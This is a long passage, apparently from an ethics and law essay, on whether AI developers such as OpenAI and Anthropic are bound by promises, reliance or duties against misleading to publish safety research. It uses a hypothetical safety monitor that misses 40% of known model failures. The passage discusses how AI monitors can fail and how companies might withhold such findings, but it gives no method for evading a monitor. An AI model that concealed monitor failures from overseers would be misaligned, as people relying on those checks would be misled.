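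Readers who never believed OpenAI are a bigger problem. If the duty depends on successful reassurance, a company with a poor reputation owes less than a trusted one, and could reduce what it owes future readers by letting people down. Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, rejects this implication, arguing that unreliable people are just as obliged to keep their promises. Encarnacion (2024), in *Reviving the Assurance Conception of Promising*, defends Scanlon against the charge of circularity but agrees that his theory wrongly leaves some people unable to make binding promises, and proposes a modified version. Raz's view avoids this problem because the duty comes from what OpenAI communicated, whether or not anyone trusted it.

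### Who received the promise

Stephen Darwall compares a promise to a gift. You can't force either on anyone, so a promise exists only if the other person accepts it, or at least doesn't reject it. Humanity has no means of accepting or rejecting a promise, and most people have never heard of the Charter. On Margaret Gilbert's stricter account, a promise is a joint commitment, which requires each party to openly express readiness to enter it with the other. Someone who only reads the Charter on a web page hasn't done that.

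People hold politicians to promises made to a crowd. In 1988 George H. W. Bush told the Republican convention "Read my lips: no new taxes", and after he signed a tax increase in 1990 his opponents accused him of breaking his word. Saying that the electorate was too large and divided to be promised anything would have been a weak defence. But voters can accept a candidate's offer by voting for him, and readers of the Charter had no similar way to accept what it offered. Hanford, in a thesis on campaign promises, argues that they differ in kind from ordinary promises, partly because some of the audience don't want the candidate to keep them. The same is probably true of promises about openness.

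A promisor doesn't need to know in advance who will receive the promise. If a school promises a bicycle to whoever wins a race, it is bound before anyone starts running. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hallie Liberto uses cases where the recipient is absent or not yet decided to argue that acceptance can come after the obligation has begun. On this view, a safety researcher who first reads the Charter in 2026 can still accept it. But humanity as a whole will be no more able to accept it later than it was in 2018.

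Perhaps someone could accept such a promise on humanity's behalf. The same encyclopedia reports Albrecht's argument that parents who promise a small child a good education also accept the promise for the child, but can do so only because they are already responsible for the child. OpenAI could both make a promise to humanity and accept it on humanity's behalf only if it already had a responsibility of that kind, which the quasi-fiduciary argument is meant to establish.

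It might be better to think of the Charter as a vow. Fruh (2019), in *Promising's Neglected Siblings*, argues that oaths and vows create obligations as promises do, though their structure differs, and that an oath has no second party. If so, OpenAI could bind itself without anyone's acceptance. The drawback for a critic is that a breach would then wrong nobody in particular and give nobody a special right to complain. Not every public resolution creates a duty to those who hear it, either. As Liberman points out, you don't promise your friends anything by announcing that you have resolved to run a marathon.

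The most convincing answer is to name a smaller group. OpenAI committed to spreading safety research "across the AI community", and introduced the passage on public goods by saying it would actively cooperate with other research and policy institutions. Universities and institutes can accept offers and complain when the other side fails to deliver. Lovett and Riedener (2021), in *Group Agents and Moral Status*, hold that people can owe it to organisations to keep promises, even though organisations have no right to vote or to life. An institute that worked with OpenAI because of the Charter has plausibly accepted OpenAI's offer, and it can object on its own behalf when OpenAI withholds safety research.

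### Whether a company can promise

A sceptic may say that only people make promises, so the Charter bound at most the people who ran OpenAI in 2018. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that an organisation is an agent if it has things that work as goals and beliefs, and a procedure for turning these into decisions. Collins and Lawford-Smith (2015), in *Collectives’ and Individuals’ Obligations*, use this account to explain how a group promises. The group first uses its decision procedure to commit to something and to give a particular office-holder the job of announcing it. The office-holder then announces it, partly because of that decision and without overstepping the role. An engineer's personal post about openness would not meet these conditions, but the Charter easily does, since OpenAI published it in its own name as the result of two years' work on its strategy.

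Raz, too, allowed that institutions can have the power to promise, although he thought its value to them needed a somewhat different explanation from its value to people. *A Second-Personal Account of Corporate Moral Agency*, by Morrison, Mota and Wilhelm, adds that a corporation counts as a moral agent only if it can recognise the authority that others have over it. A company that negotiates undertakings with attorneys general would find it hard to deny that it can recognise such authority.

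The obligation continues when an organisation's leaders change. A bank must still repay a bond after the manager who issued it retires. Collins and Lawford-Smith compare a group to the ship of Theseus, which remains the same ship even if its owners replace every plank, as long as they do so gradually. Gilbert reaches a similar conclusion by arguing that an organisation's members are jointly committed to act as a body, and that no member can cancel a joint commitment alone.

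A corporate restructuring is harder, because it can split one company into several. When a group splits, Collins and Lawford-Smith think it is debatable whether the new groups inherit the old one's obligations to remedy its wrongs, and the same doubt applies to promises. OpenAI is an easier case than most because the nonprofit that wrote the Charter still exists, as the OpenAI Foundation, and OpenAI Group has agreed to publish the Charter. Having agreed to that, the Group can hardly deny that the Charter's commitments are its own.

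### Vague words and the forecast of less publishing

A vague promise can still be clearly broken. If you promise to help a friend move house as much as you can and then spend the day in bed, you have broken your promise, even if you never agreed on how much you would carry. "Public goods" and "broad adoption" are vague too, but OpenAI would break the promise it made in those words just as clearly if it stopped sharing safety research altogether.

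Refusing to publish a single paper is harder to call a breach of the promise, because the promise lets OpenAI choose what to share. Someone who promises to give a tenth of their income to charity can likewise turn down any particular charity.

The comparison with charity fails, though, if OpenAI withholds findings because they look bad. Suppose a teacher promises to keep parents informed about their child's progress and then passes on only the good marks. The parents may not be able to name any mark the teacher had to report, but the teacher has still broken the promise, because reporting only good news defeats its purpose. A developer that shares its safety findings except the embarrassing ones does much the same.

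On Raz's account of reasons, a promise gives you a reason to do what you promised and also a reason to disregard most of the ordinary considerations against doing it. *Permissible Promise-Making Under Uncertainty* gives an everyday example. If you promise to come to my party, you should be committed to coming even if you hear about a better one. Safety findings are often unwelcome to the company that makes them, so a commitment to share them would be worth little if it lapsed whenever the findings were unwelcome.

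OpenAI might also reply that it reserved the right to publish less. But that forecast was about its research in general, and it predicted the opposite for safety research. In any case, an exception limits a promise without cancelling it. In one of Lewinsohn's examples, someone promises to keep a secret unless their spouse asks them to account for their whereabouts. That leaves them free to answer the spouse but not to tell the story at a dinner party. Similarly, OpenAI can't use its warning to justify a refusal that has nothing to do with safety or security.

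### Release and withdrawal

Thomas Hobbes observed that whoever can bind can also release, so a person bound only to themselves is not bound. OpenAI's promise would be empty for the same reason if OpenAI could cancel it whenever it liked. The power to release a promisor belongs to whoever received the promise. Van Roojen notes that if the promise is broken, that same person is entitled to an apology and is the one whose forgiveness counts.

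A company can change a policy of publishing by telling people in good time, but if it has promised to publish, it needs somebody's consent to stop. Pomona College's course notes *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche* (2023) make the same distinction within Scanlon's theory: Principle F requires A to do what B expects, whereas a warning can be enough under his weaker principles on expectations. The new principles that Altman published in 2026, which don't mention sharing research, could therefore end a policy of publishing but could not by themselves end a promise to publish. Although Collins and Lawford-Smith say that a group can supersede its earlier decisions, much as a person can change their mind, a person who changes their mind about a promise still has to keep it.

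It is much less clear who could give the consent. One university could waive its own claim but not another's, and nobody speaks for the AI community as a whole. If nobody could release OpenAI from the promise, it would be bound forever, whatever changed, and neither OpenAI nor its readers are likely to have understood the Charter that way. It is more sensible to suppose that an open-ended promise to the public has an unstated term allowing the company to end it for the future, if it does so openly, gives notice and has reasons it could defend to the people it addressed. The company may not end the promise to escape a case that has already come up. If the researcher finished the paper while the Charter was in force, OpenAI couldn't get out of its promise by taking the Charter down the following week.

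The October 2024 version of Anthropic's scaling policy included a procedure for amending it with the board's approval, so readers knew that its promises might last only as long as that version. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it replaced those promises rather than breaking them, though it remains answerable for whether it kept them until then.

### Why contract law asks for more

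A promise can morally bind a company even if a court wouldn't enforce it. Contract law mostly enforces promises that form part of a bargain. One common justification is that a state shouldn't use its power to make people keep their word merely because they ought to.

A contract starts with an offer that the other side can accept. Announcements to the public are usually not offers, but they can be. In *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* (1892), the English Court of Appeal held a company to an advertisement promising £100 to anyone who used its remedy as directed and still caught influenza. The company had also announced that it had put £1,000 in a bank to show that it was serious. Its customers knew exactly what they had to do and what they would get, whereas the Charter doesn't call for any action by its readers.

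The other side also has to give something in exchange, which lawyers call consideration. Open Casebook's *Enforceability* includes the classic American example. In 1869 William Story promised his nephew $5,000 if the nephew gave up drinking, tobacco, swearing and playing cards or billiards for money until he was 21. The nephew did so, but the defence later argued that he had given nothing in exchange, since abstaining had only benefited him. New York's highest court disagreed in 1891 because the nephew had given up, at his uncle's request, things he was legally free to do, whereas OpenAI's readers gave up nothing at its request.

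Finally, the terms must be definite enough for a court to tell whether someone has broken them and what remedy to order. A judge could not determine how much adoption counts as "broad", or what a university lost by going without one paper. Elon Musk faced a related difficulty when he sued OpenAI in 2024, because he had to piece together the alleged "Founding Agreement" from emails and the certificate of incorporation.

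A term in a researcher's employment contract could meet all these requirements. Suppose the contract obliged the company to decide on every safety paper within 90 days and to refuse publication only if it would endanger security or reveal a trade secret. The researcher would accept by signing and give work in exchange, and a court could easily tell whether the company had missed the deadline. The researcher could also agree to give up the term, for instance in return for a severance payment.

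OpenAI's 2015 announcement that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish is not a term of this kind. Employment contracts commonly state that they replace all earlier understandings, which makes it hard to argue later that such an announcement is part of the contract. Courts sometimes treat an employer's announced policy as a contract, but even then the employer may be able to end it. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California allowed a telephone company to end a job-security policy that had no fixed term, because the company had kept the policy for a reasonable time, given reasonable notice and preserved the benefits employees had already earned. A company might fairly end a promise to the public under similar conditions.

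### The three refusals

Suppose that the company in the test case is OpenAI and that the Charter's promise stands. Other developers could adopt the researcher's method, but the miss rate alone would give them nothing to use. They could collect known failures of their own models, run their own monitors on those failures and count the misses. The method is the kind of safety research that OpenAI promised to share.

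If OpenAI refuses to share the figure because it is embarrassing, it has no excuse under Scanlon's theory. Lewinsohn lists the special justifications Scanlon allows as immoral, emergency, threat, paternalistic and permission cases, and bad publicity is none of these. OpenAI also said in its Charter that it would act to minimise conflicts of interest that could compromise broad benefit, and its interest in hiding a bad result is a clear example. Only its latitude to choose what it shares could justify a single refusal of this kind.

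The worry about attackers justifies withholding the examples, and perhaps the miss rate, until OpenAI has fixed the monitor. It is a weaker reason to withhold the method, because an attacker couldn't learn from it which actions this monitor overlooks.

A trade secret is harder to assess. OpenAI made no exception for commercial secrets in the Charter, but it did say it expected to need substantial resources, so readers could foresee that it would have things to sell, possibly including the monitor's design. The promise would count more heavily against secrecy if the monitor worked well. A company that had found a reliable way to catch dangerous actions, and kept it from other developers to protect its sales, would be acting directly against a commitment to drive the broad adoption of safety research.

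In each variant, OpenAI could forbid the researcher to publish anything and still keep its promise by releasing the method and the miss rate. It promised that safety research would reach other people, but it did not promise its researchers that they would publish it themselves.

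## The argument from reliance

A company can owe people something for what it led them to expect, even if it never promised them anything. Suppose a landlord tells her tenant that she expects to renew his lease, without promising to, and then notices that he is about to spend $3,000 on a new kitchen floor. If she has since decided to sell the flat, she should tell him before he lays the floor, and if she knowingly lets him finish it, she owes him something towards the cost.

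The reliance argument holds that if OpenAI or Anthropic leads people to expect something and they act on it, the company owes them care, a warning or compensation. A critic can make this argument without showing that OpenAI's Charter was a promise or that anybody accepted it, but must find people who acted because of what the companies said. Even then, the companies will often owe those people something less than publication.

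### Duties that don't need a promise

Scanlon's account of promising includes four principles. The most demanding, Principle F, requires people to do what they have assured others they will do. The other three apply even where nobody has given such an assurance.

Principle M forbids manipulation. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Theories of the Common Law of Contracts* reproduces it, A may not get B to do something by leading B to expect a return that A does not intend to give. Scanlon imagines two strangers on opposite banks of a river, each with the other's weapon on his side. One leads the other to expect his boomerang back in exchange for the spear, then walks away once the spear is thrown across. Pomona College's *Criticism of Hume on Promises* (2023) points out that this is wrong even though the two share no convention of promising. A company would manipulate researchers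 in the same way if it recruited them by talking about openness it never meant to practise. OpenAI published most of its research in its early years, so its 2015 announcement was probably sincere.

Principle D, on due care, covers people who are honest but careless. It requires them to take care not to create reasonable but false expectations about what they will do when they have good reason to believe that someone would lose a lot by relying on those expectations. A recruiter who assures a candidate that "we publish our safety work" without finding out whether the company's lawyers agree fails to take that care.

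Principle L, on loss prevention, applies once the expectation exists. If A has deliberately or carelessly led B to expect something, and can see that B will suffer a significant loss if it doesn't happen, A must take reasonable steps to prevent the loss. A can do this by doing what B expects, warning B in time, or compensating B.

A company can easily avoid these duties by qualifying what it says. Thomsen (2011), in *Providing Assurance on Scanlon's Account of Promises*, gives a qualification that would suffice: "This is what I intend to do, but I may change my mind." If a company leaves such a sentence out of its recruiting pitch because it would make the job less attractive to candidates, the company has little ground for complaint when they believe the pitch.

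Neil MacCormick and Judith Jarvis Thomson explained promises themselves through reliance. For MacCormick, you make a promise when you speak about your own future conduct and intend your listener to see that you want them to rely on it. Their reliance then obliges you, without any special social rule about promising. Thomson saw a promise as an invitation to rely, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as planning around what the speaker will do, not merely believing it. OpenAI's 2015 statement that it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish looks like a weak promise if promising requires deliberately taking on an obligation, but a good deal stronger if it requires inviting others to rely on the statement, for example in planning a career.

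A critic can take this argument only so far. In Charles Fried's example, a musician hosts a string quartet at home, and a music lover buys the apartment next door to listen. Even if the musician knows this, the quartet is free to move to the cellist's place. Joseph Raz likewise argued that someone who overhears a promise between two other people doesn't gain a right to have it kept by relying on it. Whether reliance gives someone a claim seems to depend on whether the person they relied on invited it. If the musician had owned the apartment next door and advertised the concerts to sell it, the buyer would have a fair complaint. OpenAI is rather like that seller when it addresses people it wants to hire, but its descriptions of its plans to the general public put it closer to the musician in Fried's original example.

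A deeper objection is that the argument is circular. Randy Barnett, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Contracts*, argues that reliance can't explain which commitments the law should enforce, because people are justified in relying only on commitments that the law will enforce. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin argues similarly about morality that the ability to induce morally significant reliance depends on the same power as the ability to promise. If she is right, a critic who concedes that the Charter contained no promise can't simply appeal to reliance instead.

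I think the landlord's case survives this objection, though only in part.

The tenant deserves a warning about the floor even if he has no right to the lease, because the landlord shouldn't carelessly let him incur a loss. The circularity is therefore a serious problem for the claim that reliance obliges a company to publish, but much less of one for the claim that the company must warn or compensate.

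### Promissory estoppel

American courts protect reliance mainly through a doctrine called promissory estoppel. Its standard statement is section 90 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of contract law that has no force of its own but that many state courts have adopted. Open Casebook's *Promissory estoppel* prints the text, which has four elements:

1. *There is a promise.* The listener need not have given anything in exchange. The law is narrower here than the moral argument, which can do without a promise.
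2. *The promisor should reasonably expect it to induce action or forbearance.* The person who acts, or holds back from acting, can be the promisee or a third person. A researcher could in principle rely on something OpenAI told the tax authorities, if OpenAI should have foreseen it.
3. *It does induce the action or forbearance.* A researcher who would have taken the job anyway fails here.
4. *Only enforcement can avoid injustice.* Courts may consider how reasonable the reliance was, how definite and substantial it was, and how formally the promisor spoke.

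The Charter's vagueness makes the first element hard to meet, but a company's conduct can help to meet it. In *Harvey v. Dow* (2008), a couple in Maine had told their children for years, in general terms, that the family land would one day be theirs. Their daughter spent about $200,000 building a house on it. Her father agreed to the site and did much of the construction himself, but the parents then refused to give her a deed. The trial court thought the promises too indefinite to enforce. Maine's highest court sent the case back, noting that the trial court had not considered the parents' conduct along with their words. Similarly, if a company talks loosely about openness and then approves a researcher's study knowing that she means to publish it, a court could consider the approval along with the talk.

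Since the 1960s some courts have also protected reliance on statements that fall short of a completed promise. In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), the leading case, a Wisconsin court protected a man who had relied on a supermarket chain's assurances during negotiations that later collapsed. The Restatement has a very similar illustration, in which a baker sells his bakery because a franchisor has told him everything is ready to go. He recovers his losses on the sale and his moving costs, but not the profits he expected from the supermarket.

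Under a special rule, charitable pledges bind without proof that anyone relied on them. The rule simplified cases like the one in Open Casebook's *Grounds II*, where Mary Yates Johnston pledged $5,000 to Allegheny College in 1921, payable after her death. Benjamin Cardozo, writing for New York's highest court, enforced the pledge, but only after some effort to show that the college had given something in return.

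The rule protects charities against donors, not the other way round. OpenAI began as a charity, and its backers announced commitments of $1 billion in 2015, but it received a little over $130 million in donations. The rule might have helped OpenAI collect a pledge that a donor failed to pay. It doesn't help a donor, let alone a member of the public, hold OpenAI to what it said about sharing research.

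### Services that a company didn't have to provide

Tort law, which deals with wrongful harm outside contracts, has its own rule for volunteers. Under section 323 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, someone who undertakes a service they should recognise as necessary to protect another person or their property must perform it with reasonable care. They are liable for physical harm if their carelessness increases the risk, or if the other person is harmed by relying on them.

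The US Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), after a tug ran aground near a lighthouse whose light had gone out. The Coast Guard had no duty to run a lighthouse there. But once it ran one and sailors came to depend on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working, notice if it failed, and then repair it or warn people.

The monitor in the test case is like a lighthouse. Nobody forced the company to offer one, but customers who know about it may let the model do things they would otherwise have checked. When the researcher finds that the monitor misses 40% of known failures, the company should fix it or warn those customers. A lawsuit would be harder, since section 323 covers physical harm and courts are more reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. The rule also supports only a warning to customers, not a duty to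 publish the technical findings.

### Who relied on the companies

Researchers have the best claim, because many had other offers and the companies were trying to persuade them to join. Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, told the New York Times in 2018 that he had turned down offers worth several times what OpenAI paid him, and that others had done the same. Wired reported in 2016 that OpenAI's first recruits joined partly for the chance to share most of their research with anyone who wanted it.

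Later recruits have spoken more about safety than about openness. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's alignment team, wrote on leaving in 2024 that he had joined because he thought it would be the best place to do alignment research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left the same year, said he had joined hoping that OpenAI would invest much more in safety research as its systems became more capable. In 2025, twelve former employees told a federal court that OpenAI had used its nonprofit structure to recruit. These accounts are good evidence that people relied on the mission, but much weaker evidence that anyone after the first few years took a job because they expected to be free to publish. A researcher who signed a confidentiality agreement had reason to expect that they would not be.

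What donors could expect in return for their money depended on what they were told. Leaving aside Elon Musk, whose donations became the subject of a lawsuit, the best-documented case is Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker (now called Coefficient Giving) that gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. It wrote at the time that it expected the main benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, and one of its leaders joined OpenAI's board. A donor with a seat on the board can ask to see unpublished findings, so Open Philanthropy relied more on its influence than on published papers.

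**Academic collaborators** put in time, need publications more than anyone else on this list, and depend on a company's continued cooperation. In March 2023 OpenAI gave about three days' notice that it would withdraw Codex, a model for writing computer code that many published studies had used. Academics objected that nobody could reproduce the results without it, and OpenAI agreed to keep the model available to researchers. It had never promised to maintain Codex indefinitely, but three days was too short a warning for people in the middle of experiments. A university team has an even stronger complaint if it spends a year on a joint study of the monitor, on the understanding that the study will be published, and the company then blocks the paper.

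Governments may have held back from regulating because the companies had volunteered to behave well. The White House commitments of 2023 lend some support to this reading, since they were meant to last only until regulation arrived. But it is hard to show that they caused any delay. President Biden issued an executive order on AI only three months later that required reporting for the largest models, and Congress has many reasons for failing to pass laws. The attorneys general who approved OpenAI's restructuring are a different case, because they obtained specific undertakings before agreeing to it.

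Some laws now depend on rules that companies write themselves. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The legislature is relying heavily on companies by letting them draft part of their own rules, although they can be fined for breaking them.

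The public mostly did nothing in response to the Charter, so the companies have few losses to compensate. In Scanlon's example of the guilty secret, a man asks you to promise not to tell an embarrassing story about him, but he would have behaved no differently if you had refused. As Pomona College notes, telling the story would still break your promise, even though he has not acted on it. Someone who was merely pleased to read that OpenAI would provide public goods has not acted on that statement either, and was promised nothing. Customers are the exception because they may keep using a product they would otherwise have avoided, like the smokers whom cigarette makers reassured in 1954 with a pledge to support research.

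### Was it reasonable to believe them?

Reliance carries little legal or moral weight if it was unreasonable. The companies' uneven record is therefore important.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the 16 companies that had signed the 2023 commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations. Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, using only what the companies had made public by the end of 2024. The two agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussion with their colleagues.

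OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80.0%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, came last with 13.3%. On this evidence, relying on OpenAI and Anthropic was more reasonable than relying on nearly anyone else in the industry.

But the scores measure what companies disclosed, not quite what they did. A company could score zero for good work it kept private, or earn a point for one constructive step while doing something else that contradicted it. OpenAI's five misses also matter more for the test case than its total, because they included reporting its model's limitations and empowering its trust and safety teams. The researcher needs to rely on OpenAI to report limitations, such as a monitor that misses 40% of known failures, but a careful reader of the study would have had least reason to rely on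 it for that.

OpenAI did worse on its best-known safety pledge. In July 2023 it said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to its new alignment team over four years. Training and testing large models takes enormous amounts of computing, so this was a serious offer to anyone thinking of joining. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power. By then OpenAI had dissolved the team, ten months into the four-year pledge.

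The pledge was also less definite than it looked. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing it had secured by July 2023, though many people probably took this to mean a fifth of everything the company had. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, the team was due 20 in all, or 5 a year if OpenAI spread them evenly. That would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more machines. Outsiders also couldn't check whether OpenAI kept the pledge, because it didn't publish how much computing it had or who used it.

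Company safety frameworks have similar weaknesses. Stelling and colleagues graded 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. The grades measure the frameworks' content, not whether companies follow them. Vague wording often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept a commitment. Some companies had also weakened their commitments without a clear explanation.

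Courts sometimes come close to excusing a company from its duties because it is known to neglect them. In *A Wrong Turn in the Law of Deceit*, Gergen (2018) describes how courts dismissed most of the claims against lower-tier law schools that had published misleading graduate employment figures, because they found the students' reliance unreasonable. He argues that the strict requirement that reliance be reasonable entered the law by accident.

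The moral position is clearer, because a company that uses its statements to attract staff wants those statements to be believed and can't then call staff foolish for believing them. The company's record still affects what they could reasonably expect. Somebody joining OpenAI in 2026 can see that its safety researchers publish a good deal and can expect that to continue, but has less reason to expect the company to publish a result that makes a current product look bad.

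### Notice and compensation

One good reply to this argument is that companies can end any reliance by giving notice. OpenAI's Charter forecast that the company would publish less, so nobody who joined afterward could reasonably count on the more generous announcement of 2015. Likewise, people who join Anthropic now should read its current scaling policy.

But notice works only if people can understand it. The Charter's forecast gave no warning about safety papers, and removing a phrase about openness from a tax return does little to warn job applicants.

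Notice also comes too late for people who have already acted. A researcher who turned down a university post can't get it back by the time the company explains its policy.

The companies' other reply is that they owe compensation, not publication. *Two Contractual Wrongs* (2001) quotes the legal scholar Warren Seavey, who held that the wrong in promissory estoppel lies more in causing someone to change position to their detriment than in depriving them of what they were promised. If so, it is enough to put them back where they were. In one of the Restatement's illustrations, a would-be radio dealer spends $1,150 preparing for a franchise that he never receives. He recovers the $1,150, but not the profit on the 30 radios he was told to expect. The Restatement says that enforcing a promise in full is often appropriate, but courts don't have to do so.

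Money can't make up for some losses. Suppose a legislature dropped a bill on reporting in 2024 because developers had said they would report voluntarily, then learned in 2026 that the developers' monitors had been failing all along. No payment would give it back the two years. The closest thing to a remedy would be to give the legislature the information quickly enough for it to act. The same is true of a customer still running the faulty monitor. This is the best argument from reliance for a duty to disclose, though it doesn't establish a duty to permit publication. It also depends on showing that the legislature held back because of what the companies said, and nobody has yet shown this convincingly.

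### A researcher who turned down a university

Suppose the researcher in the test case had two offers. A university would have paid her $150,000 a year and left her free to publish. The company offered $350,000, and its recruiter told her that safety researchers there publish their work. She chose the company, spent $20,000 on moving, and worked there for three years, mostly on the monitor. The company then refused to let her publish her paper. With little to show for the three years, she returned to academia in a post that pays $110,000 a year, and she will stay there for 20 years.

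Her reliance loss is the difference between her position now and the position she would have been in if she had never believed the recruiter. At the company she earned $600,000 more than the university would have paid, or $580,000 after the cost of moving. Over the next 20 years she will earn $40,000 a year less than she would have. That comes to $800,000, or about $595,000 on the day she leaves when discounted at 3% a year, so she is about $15,000 worse off.

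If the company had to compensate her as if the recruiter's statement had been true, it would owe her much more. She would have kept her three years of high pay and then, with the paper published, taken a post at $150,000, so her loss is the whole $595,000. The difference between the two measures is nearly forty times her reliance loss.

A court that accepted her claim might well choose the smaller one. In *Grouse v. Group Health Plan* (1981), a Minnesota pharmacist quit his job and declined another offer because a clinic had hired him, but the clinic then withdrew its offer. The state's highest court allowed him damages but measured them mainly by what he lost by leaving one job and declining the other, rather than by what the clinic would have paid him. The researcher would also have to show that she took the job because of what the recruiter said, which is difficult given the $200,000 difference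 in salary.

*The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, by Fuller and Perdue, offers her an argument for more. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, if B turned down an equally good offer to rely on A, what B lost by relying is worth as much as what A promised. The researcher gave up a post in which she could have published freely, so perhaps she lost the freedom to publish, and the fitting remedy is permission. But the two offers weren't equivalent. At the university she would have published different work, since only the company could give her access to the monitor and its records, which this paper required.

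How much the company owes her also depends on when it warned her. If it had told her before she declined the university post that it might refuse papers for commercial reasons, it would owe her nothing on this argument. If it had told her in her first month, she would already have lost the post, but she could have picked a safer topic and saved much of her later career. It owes her most if it encouraged the study for three years, knowing she meant to publish, and objected only when it saw the 40% figure.

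Even then, the developer could pay the researcher and keep the paper private. Her customers, who run the monitor, have a separate interest in the paper because they need to know how often the monitor fails. A settlement with her does not meet that need, particularly if it forbids her to discuss the result.

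## The duty not to mislead when safety findings are withheld

A customer who runs a faulty monitor can object that the company's secrecy misled them, without having to show that anyone promised to publish research. The argument is that a company that advertises its safety science may not publish the reassuring part and hide the rest. This argument is narrower than those from promises and reliance, and it applies to any company. A public-benefit mission matters mostly because companies that have one talk about safety more often, and people believe them more readily.

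### Half-truths and silence

A half-truth is a true statement that misleads because the speaker leaves out something the listener needs. Suppose the company in the test case had run an earlier trial in which the monitor caught 95 of 100 simple failures. The company advertises that result and doesn't mention the later study, in which the monitor caught only 300 of 500. The advertisement is true, but the monitor caught 395 of 600 failures, or about 66%, over both studies, and a customer who has seen only the advertisement will trust the monitor too much.

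If the company had said nothing about how well the monitor works, it would usually have broken no law. The US Supreme Court adopted this principle for securities fraud in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024). Macquarie owned a business that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and its filings didn't discuss a coming international rule that would cut the sulphur allowed in ships' fuel. When it announced in 2018 that customers were storing less oil, its shares fell by about 41%. An investor, Moab Partners, sued because a regulation had required Macquarie to disclose known trends of this kind.

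According to Justia's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the main anti-fraud rule, Rule 10b-5(b), covers half-truths but not pure omissions. Justice Sotomayor compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to telling them he had dessert. Investors therefore can't sue a company under this rule for breaking a disclosure regulation unless its silence made something it said misleading. The Securities and Exchange Commission can still punish the breach, according to the syllabus in Midpage's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.*

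According to Mondaq's account of the opinion, a pure omission is silence in circumstances that give it no special significance. Silence can be significant when, for example, a company lists the known weaknesses of each model it releases but leaves the monitor off the list. Readers will then conclude that the company found nothing wrong with the monitor.

Selective publication is harder to judge, because every published paper may be accurate. Medicine has had this problem for decades. In 2008 Erick Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration with the journal literature. Companies and researchers had published 37 of the 38 trials that regulators considered positive. They had left 22 of the other 36 unpublished and presented 11 as positive. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought 94% of the trials had succeeded, but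 regulators considered only 51% positive.

An AI developer that published its good results and withheld its bad ones would mislead people in the same way. A court probably wouldn't call this a half-truth unless the developer also suggested its published work was complete or representative. Morally, it seems misleading even without such a suggestion, at least if the developer knows readers treat its papers as a fair sample.

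### Which safety claims are specific enough

Puffery is praise so vague or exaggerated that the law assumes no reasonable person relies on it. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone. Courts often treat a company's statements about its own virtue the same way. In 2019 another appeals court dismissed a suit by investors in the health insurer Cigna, calling the statements about integrity in the company's code of ethics textbook puffery.

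OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission", which the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes against it, would probably count as puffery too. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with AI laws, ranges from slogans to definite claims. The table sorts some of its statements, along with invented ones about the monitor.

| Statement | Likely treatment | Reason |
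|---|---|---|
| Safety is "core to our mission" (OpenAI) | Puffery | No test could show it to be false |
| "We build for safety at every step" (OpenAI) | Probably puffery | It names no particular step |
| We "share our learnings" (OpenAI) | Borderline | It describes a practice, but not how much OpenAI shares |
| A model with unacceptable risks "is not deployed" without further safeguards (OpenAI) | Specific | A single such release would disprove it |
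| "We believe our monitor is reliable" (invented) | Opinion | It misleads if the speaker hides facts that undercut it |
| "Our monitor caught 95 of 100 failures in a test" (invented) | Specific | It is a half-truth if a worse result exists |

The row on opinions follows *Omnicare* (2015), in which the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if the speaker omits important facts about its basis. Adding "we believe" to the claim therefore doesn't protect a manager who has read the researcher's paper.

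Context can also make a vague phrase more definite. Massey Energy, a coal company, told investors that safety was its first priority and pointed to its low accident rates. After an explosion at one of its mines killed 29 people in 2010, a federal judge refused to dismiss the investors' suit over such statements. "We take safety seriously" is puffery on a careers page, but closer to a factual claim if the company says it to a customer who has asked about the monitor.

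### The tobacco companies' pledge

The best-known case of an industry advertising its research while hiding its findings began in December 1953. Researchers had just produced tumours in mice by painting cigarette tar on their skin, and the heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York to plan a response. On January 4, 1954, they ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They wrote that they accepted an interest in people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business". They also pledged to support research into all phases of tobacco use and health through a new committee advised by outside scientists, but they didn't promise to publish what their own laboratories found.

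In a sense, the companies kept their promise to fund research. The committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, funded thousands of published papers over four decades, but many had little bearing on whether smoking causes disease.

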